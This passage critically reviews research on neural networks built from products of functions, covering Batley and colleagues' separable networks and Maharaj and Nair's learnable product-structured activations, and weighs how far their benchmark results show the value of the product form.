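The regression tests suit the product form. One target, with 20 inputs, is a single product. The separable network explained 99.9% of its variance with 1,560 weights, while an ordinary network explained 88% with 13,569. This result shows that the separable network can find a product when there is one, but not that real targets have this form. The same table's results for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, contradict each other, because its squared error is a quarter of the ordinary network's but it explains less of the variance.

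In a test on real data, Batley and colleagues predicted the strength of 3D-printed metal from recordings of its temperature, using 96 samples. A network with 240 weights explained 76% of the variance in one measure of strength, and a network with 108 weights explained 70% in another. Both did as well as or better than earlier networks with 800,000 to 11 million weights. But Batley and colleagues first compressed each recording into a few numbers with principal component analysis, while the earlier networks used uncompressed data. The smaller number of weights may therefore be due as much to the compression as to the products.

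They matched sizes in two other experiments, and in both an ordinary layer or network came first and determined the inputs to the products.

- **Driving in a simulator.** With about 1,900 weights each, the separable network completed 50 of 60 drives and the ordinary one 30.
- **Designing materials.** Both networks predicted the stiffness of a material from 64 numbers that describe its internal structure. The separable one had 32 terms and 17,207 weights, and the ordinary one had 18,071. The ordinary network predicted slightly better, with an R² of 0.992 against 0.989. When Batley and colleagues ran the networks in reverse, to find a structure with a given stiffness, the separable network's best designs had errors 29% to 82% lower at three test points. Both networks greatly underestimated the errors of their own designs.

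The second experiment suggests that the product form can be useful because it makes the function easier to search, rather than because it fits more accurately. Batley and colleagues also use products in a transformer for text and turbulent flow, but only to generate the vectors that represent tokens. An ordinary transformer does the rest, so the model's good results are little evidence of how many product terms are needed for language.

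### Activation functions made of products

A network can also learn which combinations of inputs to multiply. In Maharaj and Nair (2026), *Deep Learning with Learnable Product-Structured Activations*, each neuron works in four steps:

1. It computes m different weighted sums of its inputs, where an ordinary neuron computes one.
2. It passes each sum through its own small learned function g.
3. It divides each result by √m and adds 1.
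4. It multiplies the m numbers together.

If the weighted sums pick out the individual inputs, a layer of R such neurons is a CP decomposition with R terms. If m is 1, it is an ordinary layer with learned activation functions. The weights in step 1 let training choose the coordinates, which a plain CP network cannot do.

The division in step 3 keeps the products from exploding. Suppose m is 16 and every g is randomly +1 or −1. Without the division, each factor is 0 or 2, and the variance of the product is 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535. The division changes the factors to 0.75 or 1.25 and reduces the variance to 1.6. Deep versions need a further rescaling after every layer. When Maharaj and Nair removed this rescaling in a test on audio, the error became almost 700 times larger.

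The paper proves that the number of weights grows only polynomially with the number of inputs if the target consists mainly of interactions that each have few terms. It mistakenly says that parity falls outside the theorem because of its high rank. Parity is a single product of signs, so its rank is one, but it is hard to learn.

Most of the experiments train a network to reproduce one image or sound by mapping a position in the image to a brightness, or a time to a loudness. In the image comparisons, all the networks had about 200,000 weights. On 1,000 photographs, the product networks brought the typical error down to 1% of the brightness range in every run. SPDER, which uses damped sine waves as activation functions, did so in 26% of runs, and SIREN, which uses plain sine waves, in 2%. On four sound clips, the product networks' squared error was about 3 to 11 times lower than that of SPDER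 and SIREN.

Such tests measure how well training finds a close fit. They cannot show that images have few product terms. One of the test images has 65,536 grey pixels, and the network has about three times as many weights. As a function of two inputs, the image is a 256 × 256 matrix, so 256 terms can always reproduce it. A close fit also required the small functions g to be waves. With ReLUs instead, the error on this image was about 48,000 times larger.

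The comparisons roughly control for size but not for tuning. In the image tests, the competing networks used their inventors' recommended settings, while the product networks used a learning rate that started ten times higher and decreased during training, and rescaling after each layer. The product networks' training steps also took 2.6 to 7 times as long as SIREN's.

The clearest evidence on network size comes from a differential equation whose solution is a function of x times a function of y. The table shows the squared error on the hardest version of this equation for SIREN and for networks with two hidden layers of product neurons.

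| Network | Neurons per layer | Weights | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 16 | 5,000 | 0.0037 |
| Products | 32 | 16,000 | 0.00055 |
| Products | 48 | 34,000 | 0.00015 |
| Products | 64 | 57,000 | 0.000066 |
| SIREN | 256 | 132,000 | 0.00055 |

The error falls steadily, by a factor of 56 when the number of neurons quadruples, but Maharaj and Nair acknowledge that the solution's form suits their network.

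The advantage is smaller on tasks that were not chosen for their product structure. In reconstructing a chest scan from X-ray projections, the product network was the most accurate of five with 50 or 100 projections, by 0.8 and 0.3 decibels. With 150 or more, a network based on wavelets was better, by up to 1.5 decibels. On handwritten digits, the product network reached 98.1% accuracy, against 97.0% for an ordinary network. Replacing the final layers of a convolutional network with product neurons left its accuracy at 99.1% and cut its number of weights from 225,000 to 77,000, though a smaller ordinary network might have done the same.
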